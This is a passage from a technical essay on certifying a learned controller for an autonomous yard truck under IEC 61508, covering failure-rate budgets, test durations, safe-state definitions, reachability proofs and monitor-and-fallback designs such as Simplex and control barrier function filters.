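Suppose a forklift comes within 8 m behind the truck twice an hour, and the truck stops suddenly on 4.8 in a million of these occasions. This entry contributes 9.6 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. A person crouches or lies in the truck's path once in 250 hours, and one time in a thousand the network and the monitor both miss the person, which contributes 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. Together they give the 1.36 × 10⁻⁵ calculated above. If the operator tells forklift drivers to keep their distance and close approaches fall to one in five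 hours, the total drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which returns the truck to the SIL 1 band without any change to its software.

An analyst has to estimate the probability p_s from driving in that situation, not from an average over all driving. For example, a following forklift's headlights might throw moving shadows ahead of the truck, and the network might mistake them for people. The truck would then brake needlessly most often when a forklift was close behind. Multiplying the average rate of needless stops by the share of time with a forklift close behind would therefore underestimate the danger.

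Component suppliers face the same difficulty because they don't know where customers will use their products. The engineer at Analog Devices gives the example of a toxic gas sensor with a stated accuracy of ±2%, in which one stuck bit makes the reading 1% too low. The error is within the stated accuracy but makes the alarm slightly less likely to go off when it should, so an analyst could classify the failure as dangerous or as having no effect. A reading 1% too high might count as safe. A company that sells one trained controller to many yards likewise has to state which yard it assumed when it classified the failures.

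### How well the detection rate is known

The 90% detection rate for the truck's monitor is an assumption in the example, and a real operator would need evidence for it. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a monitor on a pedestrian-detection network in a driving simulator. They wanted to catch confident misperceptions, which they call silent failures because they produce no error message. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The network failed to meet its detection requirement in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor flagged 29 of these, or 93.5%.

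Thirty-one failures are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely. The exact 95% confidence interval for 29 out of 31 is about 79% to 99%. If the truck's monitor had the same test results, its rate of undetected dangerous failures could be anywhere from about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 8.6 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. The lower rate is in the SIL 2 band, and the higher one is close to the upper limit of SIL 1. A failure counts as detected only if the monitor flags it early enough for the truck to stop.

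Both misses happened because the network confidently labelled the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, and the monitor's rule covered only the confidence and consistency of pedestrian detections. Yang and Wang describe this as a gap in the specification. The monitor would probably miss such cases every time, so its detection rate depends on how common they are where it is used.

The monitor raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs. Yang and Wang calculate that this shows, with 95% confidence, only that the false-alarm rate is at most 3.6% per run. If the yard truck made ten trips an hour and each trip were like one run, the result would be compatible with up to 0.36 needless stops an hour, 6,000 times the rate assumed in the example. Yang and Wang acknowledge that needless braking on a clear motorway creates new risks, and a hundred runs can't establish that it is rare enough.

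### Does a learned controller have a failure rate?

IEC 61508 distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic ones. Hardware wears out, and engineers usually assume that it fails at a constant rate under its design conditions. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. Failures of conventional software are systematic because software doesn't wear out. The failure rates in the SIL table mainly cover hardware, while software developers show that they used specification, programming and testing methods suitable for the SIL they claim.

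Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that machine learning needs different treatment. Training estimates a model's parameters from a sample of data, much like fitting a line to points. Another sample would give different parameters, and some of the resulting decisions will be wrong. They conclude that a learned system has a failure probability and should share the budget for random dangerous failures with the hardware.

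They illustrate this with a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number. The numbers in each group follow a normal distribution, and the system calls an object "right" if its number exceeds a threshold z. If it is dangerous to call a left object "right", the probability of this error is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L) / σ_L)

where m_L and σ_L are the mean and spread of the left group and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The system has only estimated m_L and σ_L from its training sample. Braband and Schäbe therefore use pessimistic values for both, allow a probability γ that each is still not pessimistic enough, and take α + 2γ as the total.

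A SIL 1 function that acts on demand may fail with a probability of up to 0.1. Braband and Schäbe allot 0.05 each to hardware and the algorithm, and meet the algorithm's share with α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. If the yard's engineers split the truck's SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ an hour in the same way, the network's share would be 5 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. The original rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ would be within that share, but the total including hazardous stops would exceed it.

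The method becomes fragile at higher SILs. With α = 0.025, the threshold is about two standard deviations from the mean, where a modest sample contains some observations. For SIL 4, the limit on demand is 10⁻⁴, and the same split puts it about four standard deviations away. A sample of a few thousand objects will usually contain none that far out, so the result depends on the assumption that the distribution is normal. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it presumes that the true model is known. Nobody can write down a comparable distribution for camera pictures of a goods yard.

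Engineers on the other side of the dispute treat a network's errors as systematic. Once the weights are fixed, the same picture normally produces the same output. A network that misses the crouching worker in the grey cape will miss him whenever that picture recurs, unless it is retrained or redesigned. This closely matches the standard's definition of a systematic failure, which Ladkin (2024) reproduces in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*. He writes that statistical methods could in theory evaluate software whose inner workings are hard to analyze, but that their use for safety-related software is controversial. He would require a learned controller to be accurate on every input within its operating limits, but he leaves open how to express this as a risk.

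On this view, a failure rate depends as much on the yard as on the network. Suppose workers in grey capes crouch in front of the truck once in 250,000 hours during the summer, and the truck fails to detect them every time. Its dangerous failure rate from this cause is then 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. In a wet winter, this might happen once in 1,000 hours, and the same software would have a rate of 10⁻³ an hour, which is 250 times as high.

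Braband and Schäbe largely accept this dependence. They require representative training data and similar operating environments for all copies of a system. Hardware failure rates also depend on conditions, since a relay rated for a dry cabinet will fail sooner in salt spray. A failure rate for a learned controller is therefore usable if it comes with a description of the pattern of use in which it was measured.

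Treating a network's errors as systematic matters more when engineers add a backup. If two relays fail independently, each with a probability of one in a thousand, both fail together one time in a million. Copies of one network share their mistakes, yet adding a duplicate channel would raise IEC 61508's cap for a safe failure fraction of 96% from SIL 2 to SIL 3. The rate calculation is supposed to correct for this overlap with a factor β, the share of failures that disable both channels at once. The engineer at Analog Devices suggests 10% as a typical value, but β would be close to 100% for identical networks with the same input. Engineers who call a network's errors random may be tempted to use the 10% meant for hardware.

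### How long a test would take

Suppose the operator accepts a rate tied to one pattern of use and wants to measure it by driving. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, the operator needs a failure-free test so long that a truck with rate λ would have had at most a 5% chance of passing it:

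e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, T is about 3 million hours. One truck running day and night would need 342 years to drive that long. The yard's twenty trucks, each working 6,000 hours a year, together drive 120,000 hours a year.

| Rate to show with 95% confidence | Failure-free hours | Years for twenty trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ an hour | 300,000 | 2.5 |
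| 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour | 750,000 | 6.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ an hour | 3 million | 25 |
| 10⁻⁷ an hour | 30 million | 250 |

Braband and Schäbe also give 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. Three million hours supports a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour, the strict end of the SIL 1 band, but 300 million supports 10⁻⁸, the lenient end of the SIL 4 band. Showing only that a truck is within the SIL 1 band takes 300,000 failure-free hours.

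A truck that meets the required failure rate may still fail the test. With a true rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, a truck is well inside the SIL 1 band, but its chance of completing 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure is only about 30%. The test can continue after a failure, but it has to run longer. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁶ an hour takes about 4.7 million hours with one failure, compared with 3 million with none.

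The test also depends on finding every failure that occurs. If the network misses a worker who steps out of the lane a moment later, nobody may notice. Unnecessary braking can also go unnoticed, because a safe outcome doesn't prove that the truck needed to brake. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe how analysts can use recorded data to simulate what would have happened without the intervention. They caution that the result depends on the simulation model.

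The log should also record false alarms and misses separately. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor in an automated car that either allows or overrides a planned manoeuvre. Their assessor starts with a few beliefs that the evidence supports, including 90% confidence that the monitor meets a strict accuracy target. Many probability distributions fit these beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the monitor after testing.

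In one of Salako and Muhammad's calculations, the monitor fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. To return to 95% confidence, the assessor needs roughly 10¹³ more correct decisions if the log records the type of failure, but about a thousandth as many if it records only that a failure occurred. The monitor is the same in both cases, and the shorter test is misleading because the log omits relevant evidence. A good monitor might almost never make one type of error, so a single instance of it would be strong evidence that this monitor is bad. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never makes that type of error, the worst-case confidence falls to zero after one such failure, and no amount of testing restores it. These results concern individual decisions, and Salako and Muhammad do not convert them into accidents per hour.

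### Drift, retraining and rare situations

The formula for T assumes that every hour of driving is an independent sample of the same conditions. But weather, staff and traffic persist for weeks, so a thousand hours in a dry July may give the operator little more evidence than a hundred. Salako and Muhammad repeated their analysis with a model in which one outcome can affect the next. If the assessor had any doubt about independence, confidence rose at first as the failure-free run grew longer, but eventually fell towards zero. A very long failure-free run can mean that the monitor is good, or that it has met only easy conditions.

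Drift makes old test hours less useful. Accumulating 3 million hours would take 25 years. The first trucks would wear out before the test was complete, and the yard would have changed its layout, vehicles and work clothes. Hours from before a change count only if the operator can show that the change doesn't affect the network's inputs or how often dangerous situations arise.

Retraining is worse because it changes the network itself. If the engineers install new weights every three months, the fleet drives 30,000 hours with each version. A failure-free quarter then shows only that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ an hour, ten times the upper limit for SIL 1. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the periods between significant updates or changes of environment. They cite methods for carrying evidence over to a new version, but these require reasons to believe that the new version is an improvement,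 which are hard to find when retraining can have side effects.

The test result applies to all rare situations together, but it is little evidence about any particular one. If a situation arises once in 10 million hours, there is a 74% chance that a test of 3 million hours never includes it. If the network always fails in that situation, the situation contributes a tolerable 10⁻⁷ failures an hour. But if the operator introduces a night shift and the situation starts to arise once in 10,000 hours, that rate rises to 10⁻⁴ an hour, a hundred times what the test appeared to show.

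Staging rare situations saves time, but the tester has to know which situations to stage and how often each occurs in normal work. For example, the network failed in 31% of Yang and Wang's difficult runs, but this isn't a failure rate for ordinary driving, because the researchers chose the rain, fog and glare.

Braband and Schäbe suggest a way to avoid most of the testing. A simple conventional system, built to the required SIL, checks the learned controller's decisions and blocks dangerous ones, so the safety claim no longer depends on the learned controller. Even sharing part of the safety requirement with a separate protective stop would reduce the testing the yard needs. The fleet would need to run for 75,000 hours without a dangerous network failure, detected or not, to show that the rate of such failures is below 4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. That would take seven and a half months on a single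 version of the software. The operator would also need 29 staged tests without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the protective stop fails less than one time in ten. Together, the two results would support the original limit of 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour with at least 90% confidence.

The 29 tests must resemble the scenes in which the network fails. Otherwise, they provide little evidence of whether the protective stop will work when it is needed. The resulting figure also leaves out hazardous stops, so it applies only where the truck is safe once it has stopped.

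## Testing whether a safe state exists

The yard's operator can count a needless stop as a safe failure only if the stopped truck is in a safe state. A truck stopped in an empty lane probably is, but one stopped across the fire lane is not. To show which stops qualify, the operator needs a definition of "safe state" precise enough to test, but the main standards apply the term to different things.

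### What the definitions cover

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997), the definitions part of IEC 61508, defines a safe state as the "state of the EUC when safety is achieved". The EUC is the equipment under control, here the truck, which excludes its control system. Safety means freedom from unacceptable risk. A note adds that the equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one, and that some safe states exist only while something keeps controlling the equipment, whether briefly or indefinitely. IEC's 2025 draft revision was planned for publication in September 2026, so it is worth checking which edition is in force before quoting the clause.

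The automotive standard ISO 26262 defines a safe state as an operating mode, in case of a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. Operating modes include "system off" and "degraded operation". This definition causes two problems for a learned controller. First, it applies only when there is a failure, and under ISO 26262 the truck that overlooks the crouching worker has not failed. Second, "system off" describes the electronics, and a truck whose computer switches off at 5 m/s is still moving.

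Stolte and colleagues avoid both problems by requiring only that the system pose no unreasonable risk, with or without a fault. They also cite Kopetz, who writes on real-time computer systems and points out that a safe state is a condition of the controlled object, not of the computer. For the truck, that object is the vehicle and its trailer.

The term "safe state" can refer to different things, as a glossary from the equipment maker Schneider Electric shows. In IEC 61511-1, the standard for the process industries, it is a state of the process, while in IEC 61800-5-2 it is a state of an electric drive. A drive that has cut the torque to its motor may be in a safe state under its own standard while the crane it powers drops a load. A buyer whose supplier promises that a component "enters its safe state" therefore still has to find out what happens to the machine.

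All these definitions depend on how much risk counts as acceptable. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, objects that IEC 61508 defines acceptable risk by the current values of society without explaining how to determine them. More than 5,000 people a year were dying on German roads at the time, a risk of about 1 in 15,000, and people kept driving. If continuing to drive counts as accepting that risk, then German roads were safe by definition, as were roads in every other country. A claim that the stopped truck is safe therefore needs a stated risk limit and the name of whoever accepted it.

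Labelling a controller "fail-safe" does not remove the need to test whether a safe state exists. IEC's 1997 text deliberately avoided the concept, which IEC thought useful only where failure modes are well defined and complexity is fairly low. The 2010 edition accepts it if the design also meets the relevant clauses. A large neural network is complex, and its failure modes are not well defined.

### Five tests

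The definitions and their notes suggest five tests. A proposed safe state passes if:

1. the system can reach it in time from every state it may be in;
2. something other than the learned controller can hold the system there;
3. the risk is acceptable in every situation in which the fallback may take over;
4. the state lasts until help arrives;
5. the system can leave it safely.

On level ground, it is easy to overlook whether the truck will stay stopped. If it stops on a 5% slope and the fallback only cuts the motor, it will roll and reach walking pace within a few seconds. A parking brake applied by springs and released by power would hold it. If the learned controller instead held the truck by balancing the motor against the slope, the safe state would be lost once the controller could no longer be trusted.

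The equipment that puts the system into the safe state should be independent too. *A requirements model for AI algorithms in functional safety-critical systems* (Klüver, Greisbach and colleagues, 2024) describes a second shutdown path that tests the main channel and stops the machine if something unexpected happens. This path has to work whatever the condition of the main channel, so the two should share as little as possible. If the truck's second path relied on the network to detect whether the wheels had stopped, an error by the network could make it release the brake.

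Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the situation. Klüver and colleagues expect stopping all movement to be a safe state for a production machine but perhaps not for an aircraft in flight, a moving car or a heart pacemaker. The automation company Pilz warns that a hard stop may create further hazards even on industrial machinery. Stolte and colleagues report a similar rule from the International Atomic Energy Agency, under which a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation.

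In the yard, the operator can go through the situations in the table of unsafe commands and ask what happens if the truck stops in each one. Stolte and colleagues point out that the answer also depends on neighbouring systems, such as other road users who have to adapt to a stopped vehicle. A truck stopped in the path of a reversing lorry is safe only if the lorry driver sees it. Where stopping is unsafe, the operator can choose another safe state, such as rolling clear first, or keep the truck from stopping there. For example, a rule could forbid the truck to enter the fire lane until there is room for the whole truck and trailer on the far side.

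The safe state also has to last until help arrives. Suppose the truck stops in an unlit lane at night and its battery can power the warning lamps for two hours. A technician who needs 20 minutes per truck can reach one stopped truck in time. But if a faulty update stops all twenty trucks at once, the technician finishes the sixth truck after two hours and the last after six hours and 40 minutes, so fourteen trucks stand in the dark for part of that time.

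Leaving the safe state can be dangerous because people may have gathered around the truck. Some automotive authors whom Stolte and colleagues review require a fail-safe system to stay in its safe state until someone takes an additional measure, such as an external reset. In the yard, the reset button should be where the person pressing it can see both sides of the truck and its trailer. That person also needs to know why the truck stopped, because a network that misread the scene will probably misread it again if nothing has changed.

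### States from which the truck can still stop

Whether the truck can stop in time depends on its state when the controller fails. For a first calculation, this state consists of the truck's speed v and the gap g to a person ahead. The analysis Hess and colleagues set out for controlled systems then takes four steps.

1. Mark the harmful states. For the truck, these are the states in which it touches someone while moving.
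2. Find the states that are not harmful yet but from which no command can prevent harm. Robotics researchers call them inevitable collision states.
3. Remove these as well. The remaining states form the viability kernel, which contains every state from which the controller can keep the system out of harm indefinitely.
4. Choose a set of states within the kernel that the truck never has to leave. A set is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted command always keeps the system inside. A control-invariant set without harmful states is a safe set.

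For example, suppose the truck is travelling at 5 m/s towards a wall and can brake at up to 2 m/s². It needs 5²/(2 × 2) = 6.25 m to stop. If the wall is 5 m away and the truck has no room to swerve, it will hit the wall at about 2.2 m/s even under full braking. The truck is therefore in an inevitable collision state from the start, while it is still undamaged.

People and weather also affect what happens, so Hess and colleagues use a worst-case version. They call x(0) a potential collision state if

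∃d ∀u ∃t > 0: x(t) ∈ X_harm

A state is a potential collision state if there is some course of disturbances d for which every course of commands u leads to a harmful state at some later time t. A disturbance may be a gust of wind, an error in the model of the brakes or, for the truck, a person walking towards it. The largest safe set consists of all states that are neither harmful nor potential collision states.

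This use of "safe" differs slightly from that in the standards. A truck moving at 4 m/s down a clear lane is inside the safe set, but the safe state it would fall back to is a standstill. The truck passes the reachability test if every state it may be in lies inside the safe set.

The analyst then has to prove that the set is control-invariant. Let b be the truck's deceleration and w the speed at which a person walks towards it. Braking takes v/b seconds, during which the truck covers v²/2b and the person covers wv/b. Ignoring delays for now, the spare distance is

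h = g − v²/2b − wv/b

The truck can stop in time as long as h is zero or more. A theorem by Nagumo, which Hess and colleagues use, reduces the proof to a check at the edge of the set: when h is zero, it must not be falling. Under full braking the gap shrinks at v + w and the speed falls at b, so

dh/dt = −(v + w) + (v + w) = 0

The spare distance stays at zero until the truck stops just short of the person. Full braking therefore keeps the truck inside the set, which makes the set control-invariant.

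The proof also shows what happens if an assumption fails. If the tarmac is wet and the brakes slow the truck at only 1.5 m/s² instead of the assumed 2 m/s², the second term shrinks by a quarter and dh/dt becomes −0.25(v + w). The spare distance falls below zero while the truck is still moving, and the truck hits the person.

With more than two quantities, computing the largest safe set soon becomes impractical. If each quantity is divided into 100 steps, speed and gap give 10,000 combinations to check. Adding the truck's heading, its position across the lane, the trailer's angle and the person's direction gives a trillion. Hess and colleagues describe a numerical method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, which treats the problem as a game in which one player chooses the commands and an opponent chooses the disturbances. The computation it requires grows exponentially with the number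 of quantities.

Engineers can settle for a smaller safe set, because a truck that stays well inside the viability kernel is still safe, but the smaller set rules out some harmless driving. For the yard truck, an engineer might use only speed and gap and treat anyone within a wide corridor as directly ahead. The truck would then brake for some people it would have missed anyway. Hess and colleagues warn, however, that proving a set invariant can take as much effort as validating the controller itself.

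### How fast the truck may drive

The full calculation has to include the delay τ before the brakes engage. For the truck, τ is 0.5 seconds, made up of 0.3 seconds for a monitor to detect that the controller has failed and 0.2 seconds for the new command to take effect. With a loaded trailer, the truck brakes at 2 m/s², half the rate assumed earlier for a hard stop. From 5 m/s, it covers 2.5 m during the delay and 6.25 m while braking, or 8.75 m in total.

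That is enough for a parked trailer, but a person may be moving. The truck takes 0.5 + 2.5 = 3 seconds to stop, and someone approaching at 1.5 m/s, a normal walking speed, covers 4.5 m in that time. The required gap rises to 13.25 m. In general, it is

D = (v + w)τ + v²/2b + wv/b

If the truck's sensors can detect a person only up to 12 m away, the truck can't drive safely at 5 m/s. Setting D to 12 m gives

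v² + 5v − 45 = 0, so v ≈ 4.66 m/s

The truck therefore has to keep to about 4.6 m/s. The limit falls quickly if a parked trailer or a corner blocks the view:

| Distance at which the sensors first detect a person | Highest speed from which the truck can stop in time |
|---|---|
| 13.25 m | 5.0 m/s |
| 12 m | 4.6 m/s |
| 8 m | 3.4 m/s |
| 5 m | 2.3 m/s |
| 3 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.75 m | 0 |

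These limits assume dry tarmac. If a wet surface reduces braking to 1.5 m/s², the truck needs 16.6 m to stop from top speed with a person approaching. If it can see 12 m ahead, it has to stay just below 4 m/s.

A standstill is therefore a safe state for the truck only if the truck was keeping to a speed limit before anything went wrong. At 5 m/s with a 12 m view, even a monitor that detects every failure within 0.3 seconds can't prevent a collision if someone appears at the edge of the view and keeps walking, because full braking is the best command the fallback has.

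The learned controller cannot be the only part that enforces this limit. Suppose it fails while the truck is moving at 4.6 m/s and accelerates the truck at 1 m/s² to its top speed of 5 m/s. Because the truck speeds up before the brakes engage, it needs 13.2 m to stop, measured from the point of failure, which is more than its sensors can see. A separate speed governor that cuts motor power at 4.6 m/s would prevent this. Where the view is shorter, the governor has to apply a lower limit, so it needs a map of the blind corners or its own measurement of the free view.

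The same reasoning applies to other limits, such as the distance the truck keeps from a loading dock or the weight of its trailer. An assessor who reads that the truck "stops safely on failure" should ask which limits the claim depends on, what enforces each one, and whether that enforcement still works after the controller fails.

### What an open environment does to the proof

Every term in the formula for D rests on an assumption. The yard's engineers can measure the delay and test the brakes in rain. They have much less control over how quickly a person approaches or how close the person is when the sensors first detect them. Hess and colleagues note that in an open environment, a system usually can't identify harmful states until it detects obstacles during operation.

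Hess and colleagues assume in their mathematics that the system knows the harmful states exactly and measures its own state perfectly. Under those assumptions, a proven safe set can reduce to zero the probability that a critical event is uncontrollable. They call this an idealisation, since sensors are noisy, people can be hidden from view and some disturbances are unknown.

For example, the truck might get the gap g from the same network that fails to detect the crouching worker in the grey cape. The calculation then uses the distance to the next visible object, perhaps a trailer 30 m away, so the spare distance h is comfortably positive and the proof permits full speed. The proof is valid, but its value for g is wrong because the worker is closer than the trailer.

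Engineers can respond by requiring the truck to cope with the worst case, in which someone might step out from between two parked trailers right in front of it at any moment. But the table shows that no speed is low enough when the detection distance is 0.75 m, because the person can walk that far during the half-second delay and into a truck that is barely moving. Under this assumption, the truck is never allowed to drive past a gap between trailers, so it could not work at all in most yards.

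Even a stationary truck doesn't count as safe under a strict enough worst case, because a person can walk into it. The analysis above avoids this by counting contact as harmful only while the truck is moving. That choice is reasonable, but it is a judgment about responsibility, not a calculated result, and the safety argument should state it. The choice might be wrong for a truck with a sharp coupling at head height.

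Alternatively, engineers can assume that people behave reasonably, for example that nobody walks towards the truck faster than 1.5 m/s or steps out less than 3 m ahead of it. The truck can then do useful work, but the guarantee holds only while people behave as assumed. Suppose a worker running from the rain, head down, comes into view 12 m ahead of a truck moving at 4.6 m/s, and runs towards it at 4 m/s. The truck begins to brake half a second later and is still moving at about 2.6 m/s when they collide.

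The operator can estimate how often such an assumption fails. Hess and colleagues describe a risk-based alternative to designing for the worst case, in which engineers assign probabilities to the disturbances and show that the probability of harm stays below an agreed limit. If someone runs at the truck like this once in 2,000 hours of driving, the truck is unable to stop in time 5 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour, even without a fault. This rate is 50 times the SIL 1 limit on dangerous failures.

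A third possibility is to change the yard to make an assumption harder to violate. If barriers prevent anyone from emerging less than 3 m ahead of the truck, the truck can pass the parked trailers at 1.4 m/s even if someone walks out without looking. The proof then depends more on the barriers, which an inspector can check, than on people's habits. It still depends on nobody leaving a gate open and on the sensors detecting anyone who comes out.

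Engineers will normally need a mixture of these methods. Worst-case values suit quantities with a physical limit, such as braking on wet tarmac, because using them reduces speed only slightly. For human behaviour, a reasonable assumption with a measured violation rate is more practical, and barriers are worthwhile where violations are common or sightlines are short. None of these methods covers situations nobody has thought of. *Science of Safe AI (2025)*, the report of a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation, lists moving beyond known safe sets to respond to unknown events as an unsolved problem in control system design.

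### Four outcomes

The five tests have four possible outcomes, which determine what kind of fallback the system needs. An assessor can start by imagining that the learned controller stops sending commands and nothing replaces it. If the system can't remain in any acceptable condition without further control, it belongs in the last row of the table below. If it can, the assessor checks how long that condition lasts and then whether it is acceptable in every permitted situation.

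| Outcome | What the tests find | Example | What the fallback has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional safe state | The state passes all five tests in every permitted situation | A mechanical power press that can stop in mid-stroke, with its guard at the required distance | Stop the machine |
| Safe state that depends on the situation | The state is acceptable in some permitted situations but not in others | The yard truck at a standstill, which is safe in an empty lane but not across the fire lane | Recognise the situation and choose a suitable state, unless separate limits keep the system out of the bad situations |
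| Safe state limited in time | The state is acceptable at first but becomes dangerous before help is certain to arrive | The truck in an unlit lane with two hours of power for its lamps | Enter the state, call for help and have a next step ready before time runs out |
| No safe state without active control | The system becomes dangerous once control stops | An aircraft in flight or a walking robot in mid-stride | Keep controlling the system until it reaches a state that holds without control |

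A system can belong in more than one row, and its fallback must then meet the requirements of each. At night, for example, the truck can stand still safely only in some situations and only for a limited time. The operator could remove the time limit by lighting the lanes with mains power. Keeping trucks out of the fire lane and requiring forklifts to follow at a safe distance would remove two of the situations in which stopping is dangerous.

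The classification applies to one truck in one yard, under stated limits. If the operator parks a row of trailers beside a lane and cuts the view from 12 m to 8 m, the truck can no longer reach its safe state in time at 4.6 m/s. The speed limit in that lane has to drop to 3.4 m/s before the first trailer arrives.

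## Building the switch to a fallback

A standstill is a safe state for the yard truck in most lanes, but it protects the crouching worker only if something stops the truck while the network is still commanding it to drive. This requires a monitor, which decides whether the learned controller may keep control, and a fallback, which takes over if the monitor decides it may not. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) set out three claims that the designer has to support: the monitor hands over control before the system enters an unsafe state, the fallback can avoid that state once it has control, and neither the learned controller nor the monitor can make the fallback fail.

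None of these claims concerns the quality of the learned controller. Winther and Fredriksen argue that engineers can therefore treat it as a black box and even let it keep learning in operation. An assessor then has to certify the monitor and the fallback instead of the controller. However, a monitor that checks commands against rules will discard any that break them, including some that are better than a conventional controller's.

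### The Simplex architecture

Many designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for upgrading control software on a running system. It pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one, and a monitor chooses between them in every control cycle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose networks.

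Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a version on a wheeled robot that drives at up to 1.5 m/s and must stay within a metre of its planned path. Its learned controller came from imitation training. The fallbacks were two settings of a conventional path follower, which steers towards a point a little further along the path. For each setting, the researchers computed in advance the states from which it provably returns the robot to the path without breaking the one-metre limit. These recoverable regions depend on how sharply the path bends, so the researchers stored one for each range of curvature. Each control cycle then runs as follows:

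1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the robot would reach by carrying it out.
3. The monitor checks whether that state lies in the recoverable region of at least one fallback, given the curvature of the path ahead.
4. If it does, the robot carries out the command, and the monitor stores which fallback qualified.
5. If it does not, the monitor discards the command and gives control to the fallback it stored last.
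6. While a fallback is in control, the monitor switches to a faster one if that one can take over safely. It returns control to the learned controller once the robot is well inside a smaller region around the path.

The handover in step 5 is safe because the robot is still in a state that the monitor approved a cycle earlier, from which the stored fallback can recover. This holds however bad the learned controller's commands are, provided that the robot started in a recoverable state and the predictions are accurate. When Jäger and colleagues simulated the robot with the same equations as in the proof, predicting one cycle ahead was enough. They then needed a more realistic simulator to find out how far ahead the monitor has to predict on a real robot. On the robot itself, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to decide and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of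 the control cycle.

### Filters that correct a command

Handing over control completely is unnecessary when a slightly different command would be safe. A filter based on a control barrier function changes the command only as much as it has to. The function h measures how far the system is from the edge of its safe set. For the truck, this can be the spare distance from the previous section, h = g − v²/2b − wv/b, where g is the gap to a person, v the truck's speed, b its braking rate and w the person's walking speed. Hess and colleagues give the condition that h has to meet in every state of the safe set, here without disturbances:

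sup_u ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here x is the state, u is a permitted command, and f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes under that command, so ∇h · f is the rate at which h changes. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h, so −α(h) is the fastest loss of margin allowed. The symbol sup_u refers to the best available command, so at least one command has to respect the limit. The system may use up its margin quickly when far from the edge, but only slowly when close to it, and not at all at the edge.

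While the system runs, the filter picks the command that satisfies this limit and differs least from the learned controller's. If α(h) = γh and a is the truck's acceleration, the limit becomes

a ≤ b(γh/(v + w) − 1)

Suppose the truck is moving at 4.6 m/s towards someone walking at 1.5 m/s. It can brake at up to 2 m/s², γ is 2 per second, and there are no delays. With 6 m to spare, the filter allows any acceleration up to 1.9 m/s². With about 3 m to spare, the truck may no longer speed up. With 1.5 m it has to brake at about 1 m/s², and with none it has to brake at the full 2 m/s². Hess and colleagues note that a valid barrier function is often hard to find, especially for machines with complex dynamics or limited actuators.

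A predictive filter does not need a description of the whole safe set in advance. It accepts a command only if the system can still reach a known safe condition afterwards, within a fixed time and without breaking any limit on the way. For the truck, that condition is a standstill before contact. Suppose the truck is moving at 4 m/s and a person 10.4 m ahead is walking towards it. Each command lasts 0.1 seconds. With the half-second delay from the previous section, the truck needs a gap of 9.75 m to stop. If it holds its speed during the command, the gap shrinks to 9.85 m, so the filter accepts the command. If it accelerates at 1 m/s², the gap shrinks to about the same distance, but the truck then needs 10.1 m to stop, so the filter rejects the command. It substitutes the closest acceptable one, an acceleration of about 0.3 m/s².

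A predictive filter has to look far enough ahead to cover the whole stop. The truck takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 5 m/s, so a filter that looked only 1.5 seconds ahead would have to keep it below 3 m/s, even without delays. The calculation also has to finish on time in every cycle, which is hard to guarantee for complex machines. Jäger and colleagues describe designs that store a safe plan and carry it out if a calculation overruns.

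The system can also mix the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight near the edge of the safe set. Jäger and colleagues warn that the commands can cancel each other out. For example, if the learned controller steers left around a person and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture drives straight ahead.

### Three filters on one braking problem

Hess and colleagues compared the filters in a simulation of a vehicle that approaches an obstacle 8 m away at 6 m/s and can brake at up to 5 m/s². A controller that never brakes stood in for a learned controller that has missed the obstacle. All three stopped the vehicle in time.

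The switching filter did nothing until the vehicle reached the edge of the safe set, 3.6 m from the obstacle, and then braked at the full 5 m/s². The barrier-function filter braked earlier and more smoothly. According to its formula, it started 6.6 m from the obstacle and decelerated at no more than about 4 m/s². The predictive filter predicted the motion 1.5 seconds ahead and braked at nearly the same point as the switching filter, although its only predefined safe condition was a standstill before the obstacle. In the yard, the barrier-function filter's gentler braking would give a following forklift more time to react, but the truck would slow down more often for people who then step aside.

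The simulation had perfect measurements, no delays and a stationary obstacle, so it compares how the filters brake but is not evidence of how reliable they are.

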